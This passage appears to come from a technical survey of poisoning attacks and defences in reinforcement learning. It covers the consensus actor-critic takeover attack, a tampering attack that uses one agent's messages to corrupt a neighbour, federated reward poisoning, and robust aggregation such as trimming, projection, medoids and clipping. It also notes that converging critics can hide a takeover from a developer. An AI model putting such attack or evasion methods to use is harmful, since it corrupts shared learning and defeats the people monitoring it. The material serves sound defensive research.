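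If the attacker can also change the transitions, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) notes that the best known regret bounds can become linear, so the average shortfall need not shrink with more training. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the case where deploying a policy changes the environment and the developer keeps retraining. Its method replaces ordinary gradient averages with robust ones in each round, much as FPG does.

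None of these guarantees covers PPO with a neural network. Zhang and colleagues listed PPO and SAC as open cases in 2021.

For learners that train on a fixed dataset, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) certifies a minimum expected return that holds as long as the attacker has altered no more than a stated amount of data. The method adds noise during training, and as the noise increased, the average return on HalfCheetah fell from 96.47 to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4. For the same certified return, the defence tolerates about ten times as many altered steps as altered episodes. Since an episode has about 1,000 steps, certifying by episode covers far more altered data if the attacker concentrates it in a few episodes, but certifying by step is better if the attacker scatters it.

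## How one agent can steer the others through a shared critic

The attacks described so far put false data into a learner's own record of experience. An agent in a network can learn the wrong policy even if its own record is accurate, because it averages its critic with those of its neighbours. In cross-agent poisoning, corruption that enters through one agent changes what the others learn.

### Learning a team value from private rewards

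Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, introduced consensus actor-critic learning for groups of agents that have no central controller, such as sensor networks. Each agent observes only its own reward, but the goal is to maximise the average reward across all agents.

Each agent therefore keeps a policy for its own actions, a critic, and an estimate R̄(s, a) of the team's average reward. In the discounted version that later papers use, one round for agent i runs as follows.

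1. Observe the state s, the joint action a, the next state s′ and the private reward R_i.
2. Update the critic with the temporal-difference error δ_i = R_i + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s).
3. Move the team-reward estimate R̄_i(s, a) a small step towards R_i.
4. Carry out the consensus step on the parameters of both estimates, where w_ik is the weight that agent i gives to agent k.
5. Compute Δ_i = R̄_i(s, a) + γV_i(s′) − V_i(s), and use it as the advantage to update agent i's own policy.

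(In the published algorithm, the actor uses the averages from the previous round, which doesn't affect the argument.)

In step 2, each agent updates its critic using its private reward, and averaging the critics then makes them learn the team value. Suppose two agents' critics value both the current state and the next state at 0, and the agents receive rewards of 4 and 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, their critics' values for the current state move to 0.4 and 0. The consensus step sets both to 0.2, the same value a single critic would reach by learning from the average reward of 2.

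The actor can't use δ_i in the same way, because it would then pursue the agent's own reward at the team's expense. The agents therefore also estimate the team's reward. As a result, an agent's own reward reaches its actor only through two estimates that it shares with other agents, so anyone who controls those estimates controls the actor.

The design is still in use. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) adapts MADDPG, a popular multi-agent method, so that agents share critic parameters over a network during training. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, is less exposed to this problem because it typically relies on centralised training or a central value estimate, according to *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026).

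### What the convergence proof needs

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method converges when both estimates are linear (weighted sums of fixed features), but there is no such guarantee for neural networks. If the policies are held fixed, each agent's critic converges with probability 1 to the one it would have learned from seeing everyone's rewards. The policies then converge to a stable point, which is close to a local optimum if the linear estimates fit well.

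The result requires the weights each agent gives, including the one it gives itself, to add up to 1. The weights it receives must also add up to 1 on average, which gives every agent the same influence on the outcome. Links may fail at random, but the network must be connected on average so that information from each agent eventually reaches all the others.

The critics must also learn faster than the actors, as in the single-agent proof by Konda and Tsitsiklis. The multi-agent proof first holds the policies fixed, so that the critics have a fixed target, and shows that all the critics converge to it. It then analyses the actors as if the critics had already converged. This works only if the policies barely change while the critics are learning, so the ratio of the actors' learning rate to the critics' must shrink to zero.

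For example, the critic's rate in round t could be 1/t^0.6 and the actor's 1/t. By round 100,000, the actor's rate is 1% of the critic's. Each one's rates must also sum to infinity, or learning could stop short of its target, and the squares of the rates must have a finite sum so that the noise dies out.

Updating the actors more slowly than the critics is more important in a network, because information about a distant agent's reward travels only one link per round. If the actors updated as fast as the critics, agents would improve their policies using value estimates based on their teammates' old behaviour.

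Zhang and colleagues list robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of their approach. A network with no central controller avoids a single point of failure, but the proof assumes that every agent carries out the consensus step, and the method cannot check whether they do.

### Averaging with an agent that ignores the others

Suppose three agents average a single number, giving each value a weight of 1/3. Two honest agents start at 0. The third stays at 10 and ignores what the others send. After one round the honest agents are at (0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.33, and after two they are at (3.33 + 3.33 + 10)/3 = 5.56. The table compares this with a case where the third agent follows the rules, and a case where the honest agents also keep learning from evidence that the right value is 0.

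| Round | Third agent averages too | Third agent stays at 10 | Third agent stays at 10, honest agents also learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 7.04 | 6.53 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 8.68 | 7.69 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 9.83 | 8.28 |

If the third agent cooperates, the group settles on the true average immediately. If it instead sends 10 every round, the honest agents' distance from 10 shrinks by a third each round, so they converge to 10 whatever their starting values were. The third agent can do this without ever sending an extreme or changing number.

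A larger group only delays this. With 100 agents and equal weights, the distance to the stubborn agent's value shrinks by 1% per round, so it halves about every 69 rounds. The 99 honest agents all keep moving towards that value, so their majority doesn't dilute it.

The proof's condition on the weights an agent receives no longer holds. In the three-agent example, the stubborn agent receives 1/3 from each honest agent and 1 from itself, a total of 5/3, while each honest agent receives only 2/3.

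In the last column, the honest agents move 10% of the way towards 0 before each averaging step, and they settle at about 8.33. If they moved only 1% of the way, they would settle at 9.80. The learning rates in the convergence proof shrink to zero, so the honest agents' own evidence eventually has no effect on where they settle. With a constant learning rate, their evidence would still have a small effect.

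### The takeover attack

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021), in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used this weakness to attack the whole learning process. Their adversary is one of the agents in the group. Like the other agents, it updates its critic and reward estimate from its own reward and sends the parameters to its neighbours, but it skips the consensus step.

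The adversary needs only the same kind of critic as the other agents, which the protocol requires anyway. It doesn't have to know their parameters or rewards, predict their updates, or design its messages around them. Its messages are genuine results of learning, but for the wrong objective. It may also replace its own reward with any bounded false one, and so choose what the network will optimise for.

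The first theorem concerns the critics while the policies stay fixed. It states that every agent's critic and reward estimate converge, with probability 1, to the adversary's. The limit satisfies the same equations as in the attack-free case, except that the adversary's reward replaces the team's average. For the critic, the condition is that

average of [ feature(s) × (R_adv + γV(s′) − V(s)) ] = 0

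for every feature, where R_adv is the adversary's reward and the average runs over the states that the current policies visit. If the critic has a separate feature for each state, V is exactly the adversary's expected return.

The proof has three parts:

- All parameters stay bounded, so no estimate runs off to infinity.
- The adversary's estimates converge. Since it ignores everyone else, this is ordinary temporal-difference learning by one agent.
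- The disagreement between agents disappears, because the averaging continues while the learning steps shrink.

If all the agents end up agreeing, and one agent's estimates depend only on its own reward, the others must have moved to that agent's estimates.

The second theorem covers the actors. They learn more slowly than the critics, so by the time the policies change appreciably, the actors are computing advantages from the adversary's critic and reward estimate. Each honest actor then updates its policy to increase the adversary's objective. The difference in learning speeds that makes the original method converge also gives the adversary time to take over the critics.

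Suppose a team has two honest agents and an adversary, and one of the honest agents chooses between two actions in a one-step task. Action A gives each honest agent 3 and the adversary 0, for a team average of 2. Action B gives each honest agent 0 and the adversary 1, for an average of 0.33. After the takeover, the choosing agent's reward estimate is 0 for A and 1 for B. If it currently chooses each half the time, the advantages are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, so it learns to choose B.

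The agent chooses B even though it receives a reward of 3 for A and nothing for B. A well-designed agent wouldn't necessarily find this suspicious. In an honest team, it might also have to give up a reward of 3 for a larger gain elsewhere, and it can't see the other agents' rewards to check.

As with false rewards, PPO's clip would probably only slow the process.

### How far the theorems reach

The theorems cover only one adversary, which sends the same parameters to all its neighbours. Two adversaries with different rewards would never agree, so the third part of the proof would fail. In the averaging example, two honest agents facing stubborn agents fixed at 10 and 0, with all weights at 1/4, would settle at 5. Neither attacker would have full control, but the honest agents' own values would still have no effect on where they settle.

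Both estimates must also be linear, and the network must be connected on average. The remaining conditions are mostly technical and come from the original convergence proof. For example, rewards must be bounded, and every policy must give every action a nonzero probability.

The actors converge at best to a local optimum of the adversary's objective, and errors in the linear estimates can move them further from it. Figura and colleagues therefore prove that the adversary decides what the others try to maximise, but how well they do so depends on the learning method. They chose this narrow attack because it is enough to show that the standard method is fragile. An adversary that sent different parameters to different neighbours, as a Byzantine agent may, would have more options.

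### Five agents on a grid

Figura and colleagues then tested the attack with neural networks, which the theorems don't cover. Five agents moved around a 6 by 6 grid, each with its own destination. An agent lost one point for every square between it and its destination, counted horizontally and vertically, and another for each agent it collided with. Even this simple task has about 60 million states, because each agent can be in any of 36 positions.

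All the agents could communicate, and the honest ones gave every agent a weight of 1/5. Training lasted 200 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, from random starting positions. Without an adversary, all five agents reached their destinations in the final grid the paper shows. When one agent ignored the others' parameters, only that agent reached its destination. It learned a near-optimal policy, while the other four earned much less than they did without an adversary.

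The adversary's reward depended only on its own distance from its destination and its own collisions, so once the honest agents had adopted its objective, the most they could do to help it was keep out of its way. An adversary rewarded whenever the others were far from their destinations might have done more harm, but Figura and colleagues did not test one.

The estimated reward function still converged under attack, but more slowly. One likely reason is that the honest agents' own rewards kept pulling their estimates away from the adversary's. Slow convergence would not be a reliable sign of an attack, since a difficult task or an unlucky starting point can also cause it.

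Convergence therefore doesn't show that the agents are learning well. A developer who monitored the gap between their critics would see it close, as the first theorem predicts. The team's true average reward would reveal the damage. Figura and colleagues could plot it because they ran the whole simulation, but the agents can't calculate it because the rewards are private.

The experiment illustrates the theorems, but it doesn't show how reliably the attack works with neural networks, because the paper presents reward curves and one final grid for each case without reporting how many times the training was repeated.

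### Why agreement cannot establish the right value

Giving less weight to suspicious neighbours when combining estimates cannot fully solve the problem if rewards differ between agents. Hairi, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* that no algorithm can then guarantee that the honest agents learn the value of their own average reward, even if all agents can communicate directly and the policies stay fixed.

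Four agents, at most one of them malicious, exchange estimates based on rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 12. If the fourth agent is lying, the honest agents' average reward is 0. But the first agent might be the liar, sending what an honest agent with a reward of 0 would send, and then the average is (0 + 0 + 12)/3 = 4. The second and third agents are honest in both cases and receive identical messages, so they can't tell the cases apart and will get the average wrong in at least one of them.

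They could settle for a weighted average of the honest rewards. Ignoring the 12 gives 0, which is correct in the first case but leaves out one honest agent in the second. Hairi and colleagues show that some such loss is unavoidable. With h honest agents and up to f malicious ones, no algorithm can guarantee that more than h − f honest agents will count towards the result. In the example, that is two of the three honest agents.

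When the critic has a single parameter, the proposed algorithm guarantees that the honest agents reach agreement. The takeover attack shows that agreement alone is little evidence that the agreed value is useful.

Defences based on trimming or projection accept this limitation and aim to keep the honest agents near the attack-free result. Lee and Panagou point out that it is generally difficult to say how near they stay. They recover the attack-free result exactly, but they assume that every agent is honest and that an attacker can alter only a limited number of transmissions between agents. Their guarantee therefore does not cover an adversary that is one of the agents, as in the takeover attack.

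### Using one agent's messages to harm another

An attacker who cannot reach an agent directly may be able to harm it through a neighbour. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (2022), Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues at Vanderbilt University and the University of Texas at Dallas design such an attack. They call the neighbour the victim and the agent that the attacker wants to harm the target. The attacker intercepts the parameters that the victim sends and replaces them.

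The agents here work in separate but similar environments, so none can affect another's states or rewards. They share both their actor and critic parameters. The attacker trains a virtual agent on a harmful policy, then tries to make the target's parameters match the virtual agent's.

If the target uses a plain average, the attacker can calculate the false message exactly. Suppose a parameter is 4 in the target, 5 in its other neighbour and 1 in the virtual agent, and the attacker wants to move the target a tenth of the way towards the virtual agent, from 4 to 3.7. The three values in the average must add up to 11.1, so the false message has to be 11.1 − 4 − 5 = 2.1, which cancels the honest neighbour's influence. Adding honest neighbours wouldn't prevent the attack, but the attacker would generally need more extreme values, which are easier to notice.

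The calculation requires far more knowledge than the takeover attack. The attacker must know the current parameters of the target and all its neighbours, the design of their networks, the rule they use to combine parameters, and who communicates with whom. Bhowmick and colleagues also designed a version for agents that take the median of each parameter, but it was weaker because the false value has an effect only if it is the median.

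The experiments for both versions used eight agents that ran DDPG to control HalfCheetah or balance a pendulum. The target was agent 0 and the victim was agent 6, whose only neighbour was agent 0. The communication links formed two separate groups, one a chain (6–0–5–3–1) and the other made up of agents 2, 4 and 7.

On HalfCheetah, the five agents in the chain performed very poorly on average when they used the rule the attack was designed for. The attacker had altered only the messages from agent 6. Agent 0 absorbed the false parameters and passed their influence to agent 5, which could pass it on to agents 3 and 1. The published curves average the five agents, so they don't show how much the damage faded along the chain.

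Lee and Panagou's exact guarantee would not have applied to this network, even though the attacker tampered only with transmissions. To withstand one altered transmission per round, their method requires agents to receive copies of a message by at least three separate short routes, and agent 6 had only one link.

The separate environments give these agents a possible check that the agents on the grid lack. The target could run its policy before and after the averaging step and compare the rewards. If averaging repeatedly lowered its reward, it could stop cooperating and learn alone. The agents on the grid can't rely on this comparison, because a lower reward for one agent might be necessary for a better team result.

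## Combining agents' estimates when some agents are malicious

The takeover attack works because plain averaging gives every neighbour's estimate its full weight, however extreme it is. The simplest defence is the trimmed mean, in which an agent drops the most extreme estimates it receives and averages the rest with its own.

### Dropping the extremes

Suppose an agent whose own estimate is 1 receives 0, 2, 3 and 10 from its neighbours, and the 10 is false. The plain mean of all five values is 3.2. If the agent drops the highest and lowest of the received values, it averages 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2. The mean of the four honest values is 1.5, so trimming reduces the error from 1.7 to 0.5.

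The remaining error is limited, because nothing the attacker sends can push the result outside the range from 1 to 2. If the attacker sends 1,000 instead of 10, the result is still 2. If it sends −1,000, the agent drops that value and the 3, and gets 1.

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) explains why. Suppose the attacker sends 2.4 and the agent doesn't trim it. This value lies between two honest values that the agent did trim, 0 and 3, and equals a weighted average of them (20% of 0 and 80% of 3). So if the agent trims enough values at each end, the result is always a weighted average of honest values, although the attacker can influence the weights.

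The number of values dropped at each end is H, the largest number of malicious agents that the designer expects.

### Why trimming each parameter separately fails

A critic has many parameters, and the usual method trims the agents' estimates of each one separately. In their follow-up to the takeover attack, Figura and colleagues give a small example where this fails.

Three honest agents and one attacker share an environment with two equally likely states. The honest agents' rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in state 0, and −3, −2 and −1 in state 1, so the team averages are 2 and −2. The agents model the team reward with a base, which is the prediction for state 0, and a shift, which they add to the base in state 1. The correct base is 2 and the correct shift is −4, but the attacker keeps sending 5 and −10.

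In the simulation, the agents' estimate for state 0 rose above 3, more than any honest agent receives there. This happens even if the agents discard both false numbers every time. The false 5 is the highest base, so the agents drop it and the lowest honest base, then average the two highest honest bases. The false −10 is the lowest shift, so they drop it and the highest honest shift, then average the two lowest honest shifts. The base therefore follows the agents with high rewards, while the shift follows those with low rewards.

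If each agent drops the highest and lowest of all four values, including its own, the shift, which changes only in state 1, pulls the prediction there to the mean of the two lowest rewards, −2.5. The base learns from the two highest rewards, which average −1.5 in state 1, so every visit to state 1 pushes the base up. Visits to state 0 pull it back towards 2.5, and the two effects balance when the base is 3.5. The agents then estimate that state 0 is worth 6 more than state 1, when the true difference is 4.

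### Projecting onto the current features

Figura and colleagues' solution relies on honest updates to a linear critic having only one possible direction. The critic computes a state's value as a weighted sum of the state's features, φ, and a temporal-difference update moves the weights along φ by an amount proportional to the error. Every agent sees the same state and uses the same features, so the receiver already knows the direction and only needs to learn how far the neighbour moved.

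For agent i, the new consensus step works as follows.

1. Each agent updates its critic from its own reward and sends the new parameters to its neighbours, as before.
2. For each neighbour k, agent i computes e_k = φ · (v_k − v_i) / (α_c‖φ‖²). Here v_k is the parameter vector it received, v_i is its own vector before the update, and α_c is the critic's learning rate.
3. It drops up to H of the largest errors above its own, and up to H of the smallest errors below its own.
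4. It averages the remaining errors, including its own, to get ē.
5. It updates its critic: v_i ← v_i + α_c ē φ.

The agents treat their estimates of the team reward in the same way. e_k equals the neighbour's temporal-difference error if the two agents had identical parameters before the update, and approximates it otherwise.

For example, let φ = (1, 2), α_c = 0.1 and v_i = (1, 1). An honest neighbour with an error of 2 sends (1.2, 1.4), and the formula recovers (0.2 + 0.8)/0.5 = 2. An attacker sends (9, −3), which is badly wrong in both parameters, but the formula gives (8 − 8)/0.5 = 0, so the agent treats the message as an error of 0. The formula reduces the attacker's whole vector to one number, which the agent can then trim.

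Applying this to the two-state example, with the same trimming as before, gives much better estimates:

| | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True team average | 2 | −2 |
| Trimming each parameter | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Trimming the projected errors | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The projected estimates are still wrong, but they stay within the range of the honest agents' rewards.

The method also adds little overhead. The messages stay the same size, and the receiver computes one extra dot product per neighbour for each estimate.

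Neural networks are harder to protect because each agent learns its own features. Figura and colleagues use projection only for the output layer and trim the hidden-layer parameters one at a time. In their networks, the second hidden layer alone has 930 parameters, and the critic's output layer has 31. Most of the critic's parameters therefore still depend on trimming, the method that failed in the two-state example.

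### How well connected the network must be

Trimming can also prevent honest agents from using one another's estimates. For example, a network might have two groups of five agents, with each agent linked to everyone else in its own group and to one agent in the other. If the first group's estimates are all 0 and the second group's are all 10, then with H = 1 every agent discards the one value it receives from the other group. The groups therefore never agree, even though no agent is malicious.

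To rule this out, Figura and colleagues require the network to be (2H+1)-robust, meaning that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least 2H + 1 neighbours outside that group. That agent can drop 2H values and still have at least one from outside its group.

To tolerate one attacker, any two separate groups of agents must include at least one agent with three or more neighbours outside its own group. Four agents who are all linked to one another don't meet this condition, because if they split into two pairs, each agent has only two neighbours outside its pair. With five agents, one of any two separate groups has at most two members, and each of them has at least three neighbours outside the group. The smallest complete network that tolerates one attacker therefore has five agents. Tolerating H attackers takes 4H + 1 agents, or nine for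 two attackers.

The two-state example has only four agents, so it doesn't meet this condition. But a larger network doesn't solve the problem with trimming each parameter. If a fourth honest agent joins, with rewards of 4 and 0, the same calculation gives an estimate of 4 for state 0, while the true average is 2.5.

Methods that remove the attackers' influence entirely need far more agents than the projection method does. According to Figura and colleagues, even agreeing on the exact mean of a fixed vector takes a number of honest agents proportional to the number of attackers times the number of parameters. The number of agents the projection method needs doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

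Large networks can meet the condition with few links per agent. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ye, Figura and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, cites a formula for random networks. For 1,000 agents and one attacker, the formula gives about 11 links per agent, compared with about 7 just to keep the network connected. These numbers are rough because the formula is exact only as the network grows without limit.

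### What the guarantee covers

Figura and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the honest agents' critics converge to agreement and their policies converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum for the honest team. The proof requires linear estimates, at most H attackers, a (2H+1)-robust network and actors that learn more slowly than the critics. The attackers' policies must also eventually stop changing.

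The policies reach only a neighbourhood because trimming gives the honest agents unequal influence, which the original consensus method was designed to avoid. The neighbourhood is larger when the honest agents' rewards differ more. If they all receive the same reward, the critics converge to the correct team value and false messages do no lasting harm. However, each agent could then learn the team value from its own reward, without any messages.

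The journal version makes a weaker claim, replacing the local optimum with a stationary point, which may be a poor policy. It also acknowledges that, in the worst case, the neighbourhood includes every policy the actors are allowed to have, so the theorem doesn't rule out any of them. The neighbourhood's size depends mainly on what the attackers do, so a developer can't easily calculate it before training.

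### Tests against three kinds of attacker

Figura and colleagues tested the neural-network version on the same 6 by 6 grid task as the takeover attack, again with five agents. They trained the agents for 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and averaged the results over five random seeds. Setting H = 0 turns trimming off, while H = 1 allows for one attacker.

| Attacker | What it sends | Honest team, H = 0 | Honest team, H = 1 |
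|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Estimates learned only from its own reward | Serves the attacker's objective | Successfully pursues the team's objective |
| Faulty | The same parameters every time | Performs poorly | Escapes the attack |
| Strategic | Estimates trained on the negative of the honest agents' rewards | Learns to lower its own return | Learns near-optimal policies |

When there was no attacker, the team performed almost equally well with either setting, so trimming cost little on this task.

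The strategic attacker knew the whole problem, but it didn't design its messages to get past the filter. A stronger attacker could keep its projected errors just inside the trimming limits, or send each neighbour a different message. The tests also included only one attacker, the number that H = 1 assumes.

Ye and colleagues ran new experiments on a 10 by 10 grid, with five agents that could all communicate. They left out the faulty attacker but compared projection directly with trimming each parameter. Against the strategic attacker, the trimmed-mean team overestimated its reward and failed to learn an optimal policy. The projection team estimated its reward more accurately and earned more. This is the best evidence that projection helps in practice, although the results appear only as learning curves. Training five small agents for 10,000 episodes took about 22 hours, at 7.9 seconds per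 episode.

### Choosing a central vector

Bhowmick and colleagues treat each agent's parameters as a single vector instead of trimming each parameter separately. Under one of their rules, the agent adopts the medoid, which is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the others, and ignores the rest.

They also propose the soft-medoid, a weighted average in which a vector's weight falls exponentially with its total distance from the others. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights fall. When the temperature is near zero, the rule picks the medoid, and when it is very high, the rule becomes the plain average.

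Neither rule needs a value for H. Bhowmick and colleagues prove that the result stays finite, however extreme the false vectors are, as long as most of the vectors an agent combines come from honest agents. This gives limited protection in their test network, where four of the eight agents have only one neighbour. If that neighbour is malicious, half of the vectors the agent combines are false, so the guarantee does not apply. Their proof that learning converges assumes there is no attacker.

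A finite result can still be harmful. Suppose four honest agents have critics with five parameters, and each agent sets a different one of the first four parameters to 1 and the rest to 0. An attacker sends 0.25 for each of the first four parameters and 1 for the fifth. The false vector is 1.32 away from each honest vector, while the honest vectors are 1.41 away from one another. The false vector has the smallest total distance to the other vectors, 5.29 compared with 5.57, so any honest agent that hears from all the others adopts it. That agent's fifth parameter is then 1, although every honest agent had set it to 0. Trimming that parameter separately would have removed the false value.

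Bhowmick and colleagues note that the combined vector always lies in the region spanned by the vectors the agent combines. But that region includes the false vectors.

In tests on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, the soft-medoid earned the highest average reward under both attacks. The medoid did worse under attack, even though the attacks targeted the plain average and the median. The tests included no attack designed for the soft-medoid, so its success mainly shows that it resists attacks designed for other rules. Its performance also depended on the temperature.

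### Limiting each neighbour's pull

Kandar and Baranwal, in *Taming Byzantine Adversaries in Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, limit how far each neighbour can move an agent's critic. They adapt ClippedGossip, a rule from distributed optimisation:

v_i ← v_i + Σ_k w_ik × min(1, τ/‖v_k − v_i‖) × (v_k − v_i)

If a neighbour's vector is more than τ away, the agent treats it as if it were only τ away in the same direction. Kandar and Baranwal set τ to 0.5.

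The table applies each rule to the first example, in which the agent holds 1 and its honest neighbours send 0, 2 and 3. The honest mean is 1.5.

| Rule | Attacker sends 10 | Attacker sends −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| Trimmed mean, H = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Medoid | 2 | 1 |
| Soft-medoid, temperature 1 | 1.98 | 1.02 |
| ClippedGossip, τ = 0.5, equal weights | 1.2 | 1 |

ClippedGossip gives the attacker the least influence here, but it also limits the honest neighbours, so the agent stays close to its own estimate.

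A fixed τ fails when the learning rate becomes small. In the previous section's example of an agent that stays at 10, the two honest agents settled at 8.33 without clipping when their own evidence moved them 10% of the way back to 0 each round. With τ = 0.5, the attacker can pull them by at most 0.5/3 = 0.167 per round, so they settle at 1.67. But if their own evidence moves them back by only 1% per round, they settle at 9.80, the same as without clipping, because even this limited pull is stronger than their correction. The convergence proofs require the learning rate to shrink, so τ would have to shrink too.

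Kandar and Baranwal's convergence proof for the clipped version has a serious flaw. They adapt a theorem about gradient descent by replacing the learning rate with an expression that contains the temporal-difference error. They then claim in a lemma that this error can never exceed 0, which they derive by replacing both V(s) and V(s′) with their largest possible value, even though V(s) has a minus sign. But if both values are 0 and the reward is 1, the error is 1. And if the lemma were true, the learning rate in the adapted theorem could never be positive.

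An attacker can also corrupt the probability ratio that the algorithm's agents use to learn off-policy, which means training one policy on experience collected with another. The agents calculate this ratio for the team's joint action by averaging the logarithms of their individual ratios. Clipping protects the critic parameters but not this average. In a team of four, an attacker that shifts the average by 1 changes the joint ratio by a factor of about 55, and that ratio multiplies the updates to both the actor and the critic.

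The experiment used four agents on a 6 by 6 grid for 1,900 episodes, with one greedy attacker that skipped the consensus step. With plain averaging, the attacker did well and the other agents did worse than they had without an attacker. With ClippedGossip, the other agents overcame the attack. This suggests that clipping can stop a simple takeover, but the learning curves come from a single small task.

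### What combining rules cannot fix

The designer has to guess how much protection the team needs. If a second attacker also sends 10 in the first example, an agent with H = 1 drops only one of the false values and gets 4. Setting H = 2 would bring the result back to 2. But with only the original four neighbours, an agent with H = 2 would drop all four values, two at each end, and have to learn alone. The soft-medoid and ClippedGossip don't use H, but the designer still has to choose a temperature for the soft-medoid or τ for ClippedGossip.

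Trimming can also discard the estimate of an honest agent whose reward is unusual. Suppose five honest robots are choosing between two plans. The first gives one robot a reward of 10 and the others nothing, for an average of 2. The second gives every robot 1. The first plan is better for the team, but with H = 1 the other four robots drop the 10 and value the plan at 0. Repeated averaging then pulls the fifth robot's estimate down towards theirs, and the team picks the worse plan. The agents in the grid tests all had similar reward functions, so those tests would probably not have revealed this problem.

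Hairi and colleagues' impossibility result means no rule can fully avoid this loss if any agent might be malicious. Lee and Panagou avoid it only by trusting every agent. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) also aims for full resilience, for agents that learn action values.

A malicious agent can also do harm without sending false messages. In Ye and colleagues' grid, an agent can't enter an occupied square, so an attacker could block an honest agent from its destination by staying there. The honest agent would then lose at least one point per step, even if its critic were perfect. Figura and colleagues therefore define success as the best the honest agents can do given how the attackers behave. They suggest that agents might identify an attacker by monitoring one another's policies, but they don't propose a method.

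## Poisoned updates in federated training

In federated reinforcement learning, a central server combines updates from participants that don't communicate directly with one another. Hospitals, for example, could jointly train a policy for recommending treatments without sharing patient records. The server receives only the hospitals' updates, so it can't check the experience used to compute them.

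### One round of training

With an actor-critic learner such as PPO, a round usually goes like this:

1. The server sends every participant the current global policy and critic.
2. Each participant runs the policy in its own copy of the environment and trains both networks for several local steps.
3. It sends the new parameters back to the server, but not the experience.
4. The server merges the submissions, usually by averaging them, and starts the next round with the result.

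Learners without a critic exchange only a policy. In some systems the participants send gradients and the server makes the update.

Because the environments are separate, a malicious participant can't block another's path, as it could on the grid. It can do harm only through the updates it submits, and averaging dilutes them. Suppose three honest participants each raise a parameter by 1 and a malicious one lowers it by 1. The average rises by 0.5, so the attack halves the progress but doesn't reverse it. To do more harm, the attacker needs more malicious participants, larger updates, or honest updates that partly cancel each other out.

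### A private critic and a public one

*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) presents an attack that falsifies the rewards one participant trains on. The attacker might be the participant itself or an outsider with access to its sensors, and it sees only that participant's experience and the models the server sends out. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*.

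At each local step, the attacker may change the sequence of rewards by a Euclidean distance of at most κ. It works out how the training objective depends on each reward, then moves the rewards a distance κ in the direction that lowers the objective fastest.

In the actor-critic version, the attacker trains two critics. The public critic learns from the false rewards, and the participant submits it along with its policy, which corrupts both of the server's networks. The attacker keeps the private critic, which learns from the true rewards, like the attacker's own critic in VA2C-P.

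A saboteur needs a private critic as well as the public one, because false rewards distort the public critic's estimates. Suppose a state is really worth 10 but the public critic values it at 6, and an action there brings a return of 8. The action's true advantage is −2, so the saboteur should encourage it. The public critic would put the advantage at +2, which would lead the saboteur to discourage a bad action. The merged critic also replaces the public one at the start of every round, while the private critic keeps what it has learned. Ma and colleagues argue that VA2C-P works less well in federated training because its critic restarts so often. Their own PPO attack did less damage when they tried it with a single critic.

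The private critic's role is less clear from the published formula. At the start of a PPO update, every probability ratio is 1, so adding 1 to a reward raises the plain objective by the same amount whatever the critic predicts. The critic affects the direction of the attack only once the ratios have moved away from 1, when the sign of the advantage determines whether the clip applies.

### What the degradation theorem assumes

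Ma and colleagues prove that the attack can strictly lower the objective averaged over all participants. The theorem assumes that the server takes a plain average, that each participant makes one gradient step per round, and that the attacker poisons one participant in the latest round only. From their proof, the guaranteed drop is at least

κα_aB/n − Lκ²/2

where n is the number of participants, α_a is the actor's learning rate, and L limits how sharply the objective can curve as the rewards change. B measures how strongly the attacker's change, passed on through the policy update, pushes the shared objective down.

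If α_aB = 1 and L = 1, the largest guaranteed drop with four participants is about 0.031, at κ = 0.25. With eight participants it is about 0.008, a quarter as much. With four participants, the theorem guarantees no drop beyond κ = 0.5, although a larger attack may well do more harm in practice.

The theorem also requires B to be positive, which is a restrictive condition. Ma and colleagues work through a case with one parameter and one reward, in which B is positive if the reward curve bends upwards or bends downwards extremely sharply. At the experiments' learning rate of 0.001, the downward bend would need a second derivative below −1,000. The curve bends downwards near a peak, where training ought to end up, so the guarantee would usually not apply there.

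### Tests on policy gradient and PPO

The experiments used vanilla policy gradient and PPO on standard tasks such as CartPole, InvertedPendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Training lasted 200 rounds, with five local steps per round in the journal version and 50 in the earlier version. A single attacker had a budget of κ = 1.

For each task, Ma and colleagues report the largest group that one attacker could poison. With vanilla policy gradient, this was four participants on CartPole and Hopper and three on InvertedPendulum and Walker2d. With PPO, it was three on InvertedPendulum and four on the other tasks. The malicious share was therefore 25% or 33%. On CartPole, the attack on vanilla policy gradient failed with five participants. The paper presents the results as learning curves averaged over five seeds, so the exact loss of return cannot be read from them.

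In the PPO tests, the gap between clean and poisoned training appeared sooner than with vanilla policy gradient, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the two critics. Random false rewards and a federated version of VA2C-P left PPO close to its clean performance.

However, the random attack is a weak baseline. It subtracts a random amount between 0 and κ from every reward, so it hardly favours one action over another. The same is true of the randomly timed penalties that Xu and colleagues tested. In CartPole, where each step earns 1, the agent would still get about 0.5 for keeping the pole up. Over 300 steps, the random attack also makes a total change of about 10κ, ten times the budget of the designed attack.

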